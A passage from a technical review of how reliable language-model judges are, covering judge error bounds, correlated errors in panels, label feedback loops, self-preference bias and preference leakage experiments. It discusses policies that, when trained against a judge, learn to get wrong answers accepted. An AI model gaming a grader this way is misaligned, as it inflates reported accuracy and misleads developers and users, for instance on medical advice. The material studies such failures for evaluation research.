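If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge with a false-negative rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 60% accepts 66.5% + 18% = 84.5% of them, which is 14.5 points above the true accuracy. This gap can also be negative, as it was for the grader in the first section that misjudged ten answers at random.

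Zhou's bound means only that a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers, so no correct measurement could violate it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The substantive claim is that training against the judge pushes the false-positive rate towards 1 without changing accuracy. That claim is empirical, and in Zhou's main experiment the gap came within six points of the bound.

The formula still helps show which policies are most prone to inflated scores. If training raises only the false-positive rate, from 60% to 90%, the reported score rises by 24 points for a policy with 20% accuracy and by 3 points for one with 90%. Zhou's practical ceiling on the gap, one minus the accuracy before training, assumes that training does not lower accuracy. If accuracy falls, the possible gap widens. A small average gap can also hide serious errors, since a chatbot that is right 99% of the time may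 still get every question about the blood thinner warfarin wrong.

### A judge that answers first

A judge can solve the problem itself and accept the policy's answer only if the two match exactly. If its own answer does not depend on the policy's, Zhou proves that

$$\text{FPR}\le 1-S$$

where S is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy gets wrong. The proof takes one step: to accept a wrong answer, the judge must have produced the same wrong answer, so it must itself have been wrong. Zhou puts the ceiling at 7% for a judge that solves 93% of the problems.

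The bound can also test whether the judge answered independently. Zhou told a judge to solve the problem before scoring, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. This exceeds the ceiling by Δ = 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649, which implies at least 2Δ² = 0.84 nats (1.2 bits) of mutual information between the judge's answer and the policy's, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The calculation assumes that the judge solved the problem and compared its answer with the policy's, as instructed. It may instead have scored without solving the problem, which would be just as bad for the developer.

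Independence in this proof means only that the judge didn't use the policy's answer. The two may still make the same mistakes, which would make the bound almost useless. Suppose a policy gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and the judge gets 7 wrong. If the judge's errors fall at random, S is about 93% and the ceiling is about 7%. If all seven fall among the policy's ten, S is 30% and the ceiling is 70%. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection. In the main experiment, the two sets of errors were unlikely to overlap often, because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning and the same model solved most of the problems when acting as judge.

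*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Judges consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. The formula for the gap accounts for both errors, since a weaker model has more wrong answers that the judge may share and a stronger one has more correct answers that the judge can't reproduce. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, a policy would get no credit for solving problems the judge can't solve. This grading method also requires answers that can match exactly, which excludes most medical advice.

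### Why more votes need not help

Developers often ask a judge several times, or ask several judges, and take a vote. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives the conditions under which repetition makes the verdict reliable. The checker must accept any given answer with probability at most 1/3 or at least 2/3, and the runs must be independent. The majority of N runs then differs from the checker's usual verdict with probability at most e<sup>−N/18</sup>, or about 0.4% for 99 runs. Showing that the usual verdict is correct requires a separate argument. If a judge accepts a dangerous answer about ibuprofen 70% of the time, the majority of 99 runs will accept it at least 99.6% of the time.

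Using different judges helps if they notice different things. Zhou studies the case in which they don't. Let s measure how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let judge i accept it with probability q<sub>i</sub>(s), which never falls as s rises. Given s, the judges decide independently. The false-positive rate of a panel that requires unanimity is then

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{all}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i q_i(s)\Big]\;\ge\;\prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[q_i(s)\big]$$

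where 𝔼 is the average over wrong answers. The right-hand side is the rate that fully independent judges would achieve.

In this example, three judges each accept 90% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of implausible ones. The second column gives results when half the wrong answers are plausible, and the third after training has made all of them plausible.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted, half plausible | Wrong answers accepted, all plausible |
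|---|---|---|
| One judge | 50% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 50% | 97.2% |
| All three must accept | 36.5% | 72.9% |

In the first case, requiring all the judges to agree would have let through only 12.5% if they were independent. The majority vote does no better than one judge, and does worse after training.

Zhou extends the result to every monotone rule, meaning one where an additional vote to accept can't turn acceptance into rejection. The panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer rises with s and is at least the product of the q<sub>i</sub>(s). When every judge is nearly certain to accept a wrong answer, the panel is too, however the votes are weighted and wherever the threshold is set.

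The theorem has limits. If no judge's acceptance rate exceeds 90%, requiring 50 of them to agree would let through about half a percent of the most plausible wrong answers, though it would also reject most correct answers unless the judges almost never rejected those. The theorem also doesn't apply to a judge that runs the program or looks up the interaction, since its verdict depends on something other than plausibility. Shared errors explain only part of the failure of Zhou's own panel, which came mostly from judges that were each easy to fool. After training, its three judges unanimously accepted 55% of wrong answers, but independent judges with the same individual rates would have accepted 47%.

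Correlated errors also reduce the amount of evidence in a vote. If n judges have errors of equal variance and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. The panel is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a ρ of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which makes them worth about 3.5. With that correlation, no number of additional judges could bring the panel to five, because n<sub>eff</sub> never exceeds 1/ρ. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independence predicted less than one item in the whole set.

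Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation ρ of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The effective number measures how precisely a panel estimates an error rate, so a panel of accurate judges with similar errors may still give better verdicts. Computing ρ requires trusted labels.

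### What agreement can reveal without labels

Without such labels, a developer sees only how often the judges agree. Statisticians have known since 1979 that agreement can be enough under one strong condition. In the Dawid–Skene model, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes, each annotator has unknown error rates, and the annotators' responses are independent of one another once the true label is fixed. For verdicts f<sub>i</sub> and f<sub>j</sub> and a true label Y, the condition is

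$$\Pr[f_i=a,\,f_j=b\mid Y]=\Pr[f_i=a\mid Y]\,\Pr[f_j=b\mid Y]$$

A simple case shows why this works. Suppose judge i has accuracy a<sub>i</sub> on correct and wrong answers alike, and c<sub>ij</sub> is the share of answers on which judges i and j agree. Independence implies

$$2c_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

With three judges, there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 82% of answers, the left side is 0.64, so each factor is 0.8 and each judge is 90% accurate. Factors of −0.8 would also fit, so this assumes that the judges do better than chance. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) gives efficient estimators for the more general problem and proves that they converge to the true accuracies, again if the errors are independent.

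If the errors are not independent, much less accurate judges can produce the same votes. The table shows two scenarios, each with three judges and 1,000 answers.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges right | 729 | 530 |
| Two right, one wrong | 243 | 243 |
| One right, two wrong | 27 | 27 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 200 |
| Unanimous verdicts | 730 | 730 |
| Agreement between any two judges | 82% | 82% |
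| Accuracy of each judge | 90% | 70.1% |

The votes can be identical in the two worlds, which differ only in the correct labels for 199 answers on which the judges were unanimous. These might be answers about ibuprofen that all three judges accepted but a pharmacist would fail. No analysis of the votes could distinguish the worlds, and the Dawid–Skene calculation would return 90% in both.

The votes do limit the judges' average accuracy to between 9% and 91%. At least one judge must be wrong in each of the 270 split verdicts, so the average can't exceed 91%. It would be 9% if every unanimous verdict and every majority were wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this approach by computing every evaluation of the judges that is consistent with their responses, including those in which their errors are correlated. The method can prove that judges are bad when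 they disagree, but it can't prove that they are good, because judges who agree may all be wrong.

Larger panels allow a partial test of the independence condition. If two judges share errors that the others don't, they agree with each other more often than their agreement with the rest of the panel would predict. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) presents a method for detecting groups of such judges, but its more general model is not identifiable, meaning that different sets of error rates can fit the same data. Errors shared by the whole panel are the hardest to detect. If all the judges respond to one hidden signal, such as plausibility, their votes can fit the Dawid–Skene model perfectly, but the labels it infers will reflect plausibility instead of truth.

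*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that independence may roughly hold for advisers who have not communicated, or for algorithms with different designs or separate sources of information. Language models trained on much the same web pages fit that description poorly. The condition also applies to human labels. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), known human error rates can be used to correct the judge's estimated error rates if the person and the judge err independently given the truth.

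### Labels that feed back into training

Errors in training labels can build up when each new model learns from the last one's output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove that a steady supply of human labels can keep this in check. In every round the training set gains m examples that people labelled and k that the current model labelled. The quantity of interest is some average property of the labels, such as the share of ibuprofen answers that never ask about other medicines. Suppose that, whatever the training labels, this share differs on average between the model's answers and its training data by at most δ. Then it never drifts further from the human share than

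$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds the loop runs.

The formula comes from finding where the drift stops. If the training data are off by B, the next model's answers are off by at most B + δ. Only a fraction k/(m + k) of the new data comes from the model, so in the worst case the error in the data settles where B = (B + δ)k/(m + k). Solving this gives B = δk/m, and adding the model's own δ gives the bound. With δ = 2 points and equal numbers of human and model labels, the share can drift by at most 4 points. If one label in ten is human, the limit is 20 points, and if none are, there is no limit.

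The theorem's result depends on δ being small, and Taori and Hashimoto give an example in which it is large. In a set of photographs of women in hospitals, nothing distinguishes doctors from nurses, and two-thirds are labelled "nurse". A model that samples labels in proportion to their frequency keeps the share at two-thirds, but one that always picks the most likely label calls all the women nurses, an error of 33 percentage points in one round. Reinforcement learning resembles the second model because its purpose is to make high-reward answers more common. The theorem also assumes that the mix of questions never changes and that new human labels follow the original distribution, which they wouldn't if people produced them by editing the model's answers.

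### What a model can gain by checking itself

The judge's two error rates also determine how much a model can learn from its own verdicts. If it keeps only the answers it accepts, their accuracy is A(1 − FNR)/p. In the earlier example, with 70% accuracy and error rates of 5% and 60%, filtering raises accuracy to 66.5/84.5, or 78.7%. If training then pushes the false-positive rate to 95%, the judge accepts 95% of both right and wrong answers, and accuracy after filtering stays at 70%.

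*Mind the Gap* (2024) uses the term "generation–verification gap" for the improvement available from such filtering or reweighting. The gap can't exceed 1 point for a model that is already 99% accurate, and the remaining errors are likely to be subtle ones that only a very strong verifier would catch. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the difference between a model's ability to solve and its ability to verify as what drives improvement. In this theory, capability approaches a maximum exponentially, and a limited amount of outside data may raise that maximum by improving the verifier. The paper's experiments found curves of this shape for several models and datasets, but many learning curves flatten in a similar way, so a good fit doesn't prove that the verifier sets the maximum.

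Lu also distinguishes finding acceptable solutions faster from being able to solve more tasks. In a small program-repair problem, an exact checker returned a counterexample each time a proposed program failed. Using the counterexamples cut the average number of calls to the checker from 1,094 to about 10, but the search solved the same 2,187 tasks with or without them. In a separate comparison, allowing edits to more of the program increased the number of solvable tasks from 81 to 2,187. Lu could count solved tasks because the checker tested each program on every possible input. If a judge accepts some wrong answers, the number of accepted tasks can grow without more tasks being solved.

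## Experiments on judges that score their own or related outputs

The formulas in the last section show how a judge's bias changes a score, but measuring the bias takes experiments. Most experiments keep the judge fixed and vary only which model wrote the answers. If the judge passes more bad answers when they come from itself or from a model that learned from it, the difference measures the bias.

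### First demonstrations and the quality objection

Zheng and colleagues (2023) described judges' preference for their own outputs as self-enhancement bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng looked for a cause in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Chae, Kim and colleagues, who review this work in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), report that the better a judge could recognise its own text, the more strongly it preferred it. That correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, since familiar phrasing could make a text both easier to recognise and more attractive. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) argued that familiarity itself is the cause, because judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words they find predictable.

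A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. A model that writes the better answer in 70% of comparisons should choose its own answer 70% of the time. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that much of this preference was explained by those answers being better. Judges still tended to choose their own answers when these were objectively worse.

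Even that remaining preference may be overstated. According to Chae and colleagues, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg et al., 2026) attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty. A model usually gives wrong answers to questions it finds hard, and it would often misjudge anyone's answers to those questions. An experiment that counts all such errors as self-preference will overstate the bias.

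### Criteria that a program can check

The quality objection is much weaker when a program can check whether an answer meets a criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two public benchmarks of this kind. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden tests, and they used 5,685 tests from 177 problems. They treated each instruction or test as one criterion. Twelve models from five families wrote answers, and each model then judged all the answers, one criterion at a time.

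Their measure uses only the criteria that an answer really failed:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

The ratio is the share of its own failures that a judge marks as passes, divided by the share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as passes. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family, because the judge may favour those too. For example, Qwen3 235B failed 65 instructions on IFEval and, as judge, marked 52 of those failures (80%) as passes. It did the same for 62% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio was 1.30.

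On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most were very close to it and only two were significantly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but that is based on just 7 wrong passes among 32 failures, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. LiveCodeBench had far more failures, and eight judges had ratios significantly above 1. Six of them were over 50% more likely to pass a failed test when the program was their own.

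The table shows six of the judges on LiveCodeBench. The last column estimates how much self-preference adds to each judge's own pass rate. It multiplies the share of tests that the judge's own programs failed by the difference between the two acceptance rates, using counts from Pombal and colleagues.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Points added to own pass rate |
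|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so high partly because it almost never marked other models' failures as passes. Its own programs failed only about 6% of the tests, so the bias added about two points to its score. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was only 1.3, but the bias added about seven points because its programs failed more than a third of the tests and it marked most of those failures as passes. Its leniency toward all models would have added about another 21 points. For weak judges, general leniency is a bigger problem than self-preference.

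### Subtle mistakes or favouritism

Even with objective criteria, GPT-5 might pass more of its own failures because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs according to how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. Among programs on which the judges were right 50 to 80% of the time, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15. They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen3 235B's. The difficulty of spotting mistakes therefore explains part of the ratio of 20, but not all of it.

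None of these controls separates favouritism from a blind spot. Suppose GPT-5 misreads a problem and writes a program that gives the wrong output for an empty list. When it judges the program, it may misread the problem in the same way and pass it. It might pass another model's program with the same bug just as readily, but if other models' programs fail for different reasons, it may catch those errors and so appear to favour its own work. Favouritism and blind spots both make the score too high, but hiding the author's identity could stop only the favouritism.

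The evidence that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them is mixed. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. This fits favouritism, although a program typical of its author may be both easier to recognise and more likely to contain the author's typical mistakes. The results for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b are a reason to doubt that recognition is the whole explanation. It passed GPT-5's failures about nine times as often as unrelated models' failures, and its own about six times as often. Subtle errors or blind spots shared within the family would explain that better than a judge's preference for itself.

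Familiarity didn't account for the effect either, since the ratio was still 1.48 for the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity. Length mattered more. The ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. More reasoning by the judge didn't reduce the effect. When Pombal and colleagues set an explicit reasoning effort for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to about 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

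On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two answers directly than when it checked a rubric or gave a numerical score. The judge may recognize its own answer more easily in a direct comparison. Rubrics had no clear advantage over numerical scores, so breaking a judgment into small objective questions isn't enough to remove the bias.

### Medical answers

Programs cannot check most of the criteria in HealthBench, the medical benchmark that Tkachenko and colleagues used to test Rubricon. Pombal and colleagues therefore used the majority vote of five large judges, one from each family, as their reference. For each judge and model, they calculated how far the judge's score was from the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average deviation. The difference measures how much the judge favours that model over the rest.

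Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6. Differences that large can change how leading models rank. But five of the twelve judges, including Gemma 3 12B and 27B, scored themselves lower than their general leniency would predict.

Subtracting an average doesn't remove all the effects of leniency. A lenient judge adds more points to a model that fails many criteria, because there are more failures to overlook. This may be why Llama 4 Scout gave itself 2.6 extra points even though it passed its own failures less often than other models' failures. Leniency can't explain Gemma 3 4B's bonus. Both Llama models failed more criteria than Gemma 3 4B did, but Gemma 3 4B gave them at most 1.6 extra points, while it gave its larger relatives 8.5 and 5.8.

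The reference introduces a form of the incorporation bias described in the first section. Each judge's family voted on it, which makes the judge look less biased than it is. When Pombal and colleagues left OpenAI's model, gpt-oss-120b, out of the vote, its ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

Self-preference also depended on the topic. When a judge had written the answer itself, its odds of wrongly ruling in its own favour rose about twice as much for criteria about emergency referrals and global health as for criteria without a listed theme. For criteria about communication, they rose 6.5 times as much, though the interval runs from about 1 to 38. Negative criteria, which take points away when an answer does something bad, had a small additional effect. In the same analysis, the twelve judges showed no overall self-preference, because those that favoured themselves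 offset those that did the opposite.

### What panels achieved

In a panel of judges from several model families, each judge has only one vote on its own work. On LiveCodeBench, the majority vote of five judges reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the majority vote changed the ratios little. The ratio for Qwen3 235B's answers fell from 1.30 to 1.19, and none of the five changes was statistically significant.

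The remaining 4.2 indicates that GPT-5's mistakes also convinced judges from other families. A majority needs three votes and GPT-5 had only one, so every wrong pass for GPT-5 required at least two of those judges to accept the failure.

Pombal and colleagues credit the success of panels mainly to the inclusion of accurate judges, but their analysis doesn't show this. Their regression predicts the average ratio of a panel's members judging separately, not the ratio of the panel's vote. The coefficient for accuracy is also positive, so more accurate members had higher ratios. More accurate members may still make a better panel because they make fewer errors overall, but that is a different claim.

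They also found that dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval. This takes little effort and needs no labels, but as the vote counts in the last section showed, it can't remove errors that all the judges make. It also discards difficult criteria, which may be the ones most worth testing.

### Equal answers and the effect of capability

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) matched answers to open-ended questions by quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders.

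A judge's bias is

$$\beta_i=\rho_i-\rho_i^{\text{null}}$$

where ρ<sub>i</sub> is the share of pairs in which judge i chooses its own answer in both orders. The baseline, ρ<sub>i</sub><sup>null</sup>, is how often the judge chooses a designated answer in both orders when two other models wrote the pair. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose itself in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, so its β was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself in 19.3% against 42.2%, for a β of −0.229.

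Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed almost no bias. Most of the bias cancels out in the average, so a developer who uses a single judge needs to know that judge's own bias. The first section suggested trusting a poor mark from a related judge more than an excellent one, but that advice fails for a judge that marks its own work down.

A β near zero can reflect inconsistent choices rather than impartiality. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and its baseline was also 0.7%, because it nearly always changed its choice when the order changed.

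The baseline can't remove a judge's general taste, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues present it as a way to do so. They count each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer once as the designated one, and at most one of the two can win in both orders. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, whatever its taste. A judge that likes bullet points and writes in bullet points would have a positive β, even if it would choose other models' bullet points just as often as its own.

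The matching is also rough. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allowed between "equal" answers. Human experts agreed with the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. This agreement reasonably supports comparisons over hundreds of pairs, but some of the measured bias may still reflect real differences in quality.

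Yang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often no less biased, and sometimes more so. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a β of 0.226, compared with 0.024 for an earlier version from March 2025. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative value, and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models differed little, at 0.181 and 0.152. The choice of judge seems to matter more than its capability. The LiveCodeBench results fit this view, since GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and also had the highest ratio. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but a developer can't assume that the remaining ones affect all authors equally.

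### Blind judgments and authorship labels

Written answers carry traces of their author's style, so matching them for quality doesn't hide which model wrote them. Chae and colleagues studied models' choices instead. They gave ten models a list of 200 single-sentence story ideas and asked each to select the 20 most useful, 30 times over, without writing a story. From these selections alone, a simple classifier identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

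All ten models then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, with no labels showing which model had made each one. Seven gave their own selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, so Kimi's high ratings of them were at least partly justified.

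Chae and colleagues estimated average self-preference at 0.18 points, using a statistical model that allowed for each selector's quality and each judge's severity. Two judges hardly distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings for every quality falling on two adjacent scores. When these judges were excluded, the estimate fell to 0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Because excluding judges after seeing their ratings invites suspicion, the researchers also analysed all ten while letting the bias differ from judge to judge, and again found no significant average effect. However, the standard deviation of the bias across judges in that analysis was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality rated. Individual judges can therefore be substantially biased even when the average is zero, as in the results of Yang and colleagues.

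In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally, one of its own and one by another model. They told the judge, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not, that a selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model". The judge rated selections 0.43 points higher when they were labeled as its own than when they were labeled as another model's. Who had actually made the selection changed ratings by only 0.02 points.

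Six of the ten judges rated work higher than they had blind when told it was their own, and lower when told it was not. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings for work they were told was their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for work it was told was not. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its ratings with either label, but by less when the label was "your own".

The effect also appeared in realistic text, but it was weaker. When the ten models reviewed research proposals on a ten-point scale, the label "your own" raised the overall score by about 0.2 points. It raised ratings for novelty and excitement but lowered ratings for feasibility.

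These results suggest a simple precaution, keeping the author's identity out of the judge's prompt. This is difficult in some methods, such as the first stage of Constitutional AI, where a model criticises an answer it has just written. The precaution also does not remove the judge's blind spots, which this experiment could not have detected because choosing story ideas has no right answers.

### Preference leakage

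A judge can also influence a model that it had no direct part in building. *Preference Leakage* collected answers to the same 30,000 prompts from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then used each set of answers to fine-tune two "student" models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. It started from the pre-trained versions of both students, because versions already trained to follow instructions might have learned from other companies' models. This produced three versions of each student, which differed only in their teacher.

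The researchers then paired the versions and had the teachers judge which one answered better, using the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0. Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i when it competes with the student of teacher j, and WR(i, i) the win rate that its own teacher gives it in the same contest. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)-\text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)}+\frac{\text{WR}(j,j)-\text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

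$$\text{AVG}(i,j)=\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)+\text{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same GPT-4o student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the two judges' average of 45.95%. For Gemini's student, Gemini gave a win rate of 63.2% and GPT-4o gave 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is almost equal to the gap between the judges' win rates, which is 18.3 points here.

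| Judges and teachers | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The table gives averages over the two benchmarks. Both judges see the same answers, which addresses the objection about quality. If Gemini's student were better, both judges could prefer its answers, and the score would be zero.

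### How the leakage travels

The effect persisted with an extra training step between judge and student. In one test, the researchers trained a Mistral model on answers from another Mistral model, which had itself been trained on a judge's answers. The new model had never seen the judge's text, but the score was still 19.3%, or 22.3% when the intermediate model answered different prompts. When the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher, the score was 8.9%. With judges from older series, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it fell to 2.8%. Those judges were also weaker, so some of the drop may come from noisier verdicts.

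Developers often mix text from several sources, so the researchers replaced part of the teacher's data with human-written answers or answers from many other models. The teacher supplied between 10% and 70% of the 30,000 examples. The score fell as the teacher's share fell, but there was no threshold below which the effect vanished.

The training method made a larger difference. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% in the table. Training it on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers gave 5.2%. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, with no training, gave −2.7%. Students seem to pick up a teacher's habits mainly by imitating its text.

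Much of what the judges picked up was style. In a separate test, another model rewrote the students' answers to neutralise their style without changing their meaning. The score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The judges identified their students' answers no better than chance, so they were not favouring them through recognition. A small classifier, however, could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues, by contrast, reported a link between recognition and self-preference.

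The researchers also looked for leakage on a public leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model as judge. Three Vicuna models, which had learned from GPT models' output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher there than on LMArena, where people vote. Three models are far too few to show what caused the difference.

### The pair with no leakage

When GPT-4o and Llama each judged a student model they had taught, the bias score was close to zero for both students. On Arena-Hard, neither result was statistically different from zero. Using the same model as teacher and judge therefore doesn't always produce a measurable bias.

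A score of zero doesn't rule out bias, because the formula compares the judges only with each other. Suppose people would consider GPT-4o's student and Llama's student equally good, but both judges give GPT-4o's student a win rate of 60%. The score is then zero, although both judges overrate that student by ten percentage points. The same would happen with any bias the two judges share.

The researchers therefore had three people compare answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Measured against these human judgments, Gemini favoured its students most, GPT-4o less and Llama least. Gemini's bias may be much of the reason for the high scores in the first two rows of the table, and Llama's near-neutrality for the low score in the third. But Gemini is not the only source of leakage. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score for GPT-4o and Claude was 10.4% with Mistral students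 and 11.7% with Qwen students, while for Llama and Claude it was −3.5% and 0.9%. A developer can't predict the size of the leakage just from knowing that one model did both jobs.

### Mistakes that unrelated judges share

A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as judges from the model's own family. Pombal and colleagues tested for shared mistakes using only the criteria that all twelve models had failed, so the right verdict was always "fail". They measured agreement between the largest judges from the five families with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Alpha was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. Because every "pass" was wrong, agreement above chance means that the judges tended to make mistakes on the same answers.

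The IFEval figure comes from only 60 verdict items, while LiveCodeBench had 1,850. This moderate overlap fits the error correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, although the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. Some overlap is to be expected even without common training data, because subtle bugs are hard for anyone to see.

Measures of self-preference and preference leakage would miss an error that the whole panel shared, because they only detect when a judge treats one author differently from another. If every judge passes ibuprofen answers that include no question about other medicines, regardless of author, GPT-5's self-preference ratio is 1 and the leakage score is 0.

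### From fixed answers to a training loop

All of these experiments compare outputs by different authors, whereas reinforcement learning compares answers by the same author. A constant error cancels out of a GRPO update, so a self-preference bias that raises all of a policy's scores equally does little harm in training, though it would distort a leaderboard.

A judge's errors are dangerous when they favour some of the policy's answers over others. GPT-5 accepted 38% of its own failures on LiveCodeBench. Training on its verdicts could make the kinds of failures it accepts more common, which would raise that rate. An experiment with a fixed set of answers can't measure this, because the policy never changes in response to the judge. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make training on a judge's verdicts plateau and degenerate sooner, but they did not train a model. In *Preference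 Leakage*, the students that learned from a teacher's choices had a seemingly encouraging low score, but they learned from one fixed batch of choices, so they could not keep searching for whatever the teacher would accept.

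## Experiments and audits on tests that models write, filter or correct

Most of the judges in the last section graded answers to questions from existing benchmarks. Models can also shape the test itself by writing questions and answer keys, and benchmark builders use models' failures to decide which questions to keep and which keys to recheck. Each of these can change a model's score or rank even though the model stays the same.

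In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had language models generate 154 sets of questions about traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. People who checked the questions agreed with most of the labels. This kind of check can catch bad questions, but it can't reveal ones the model never wrote, such as a question that would expose the medical chatbot's failure to mention blood thinners.

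### One model as author, candidate and grader

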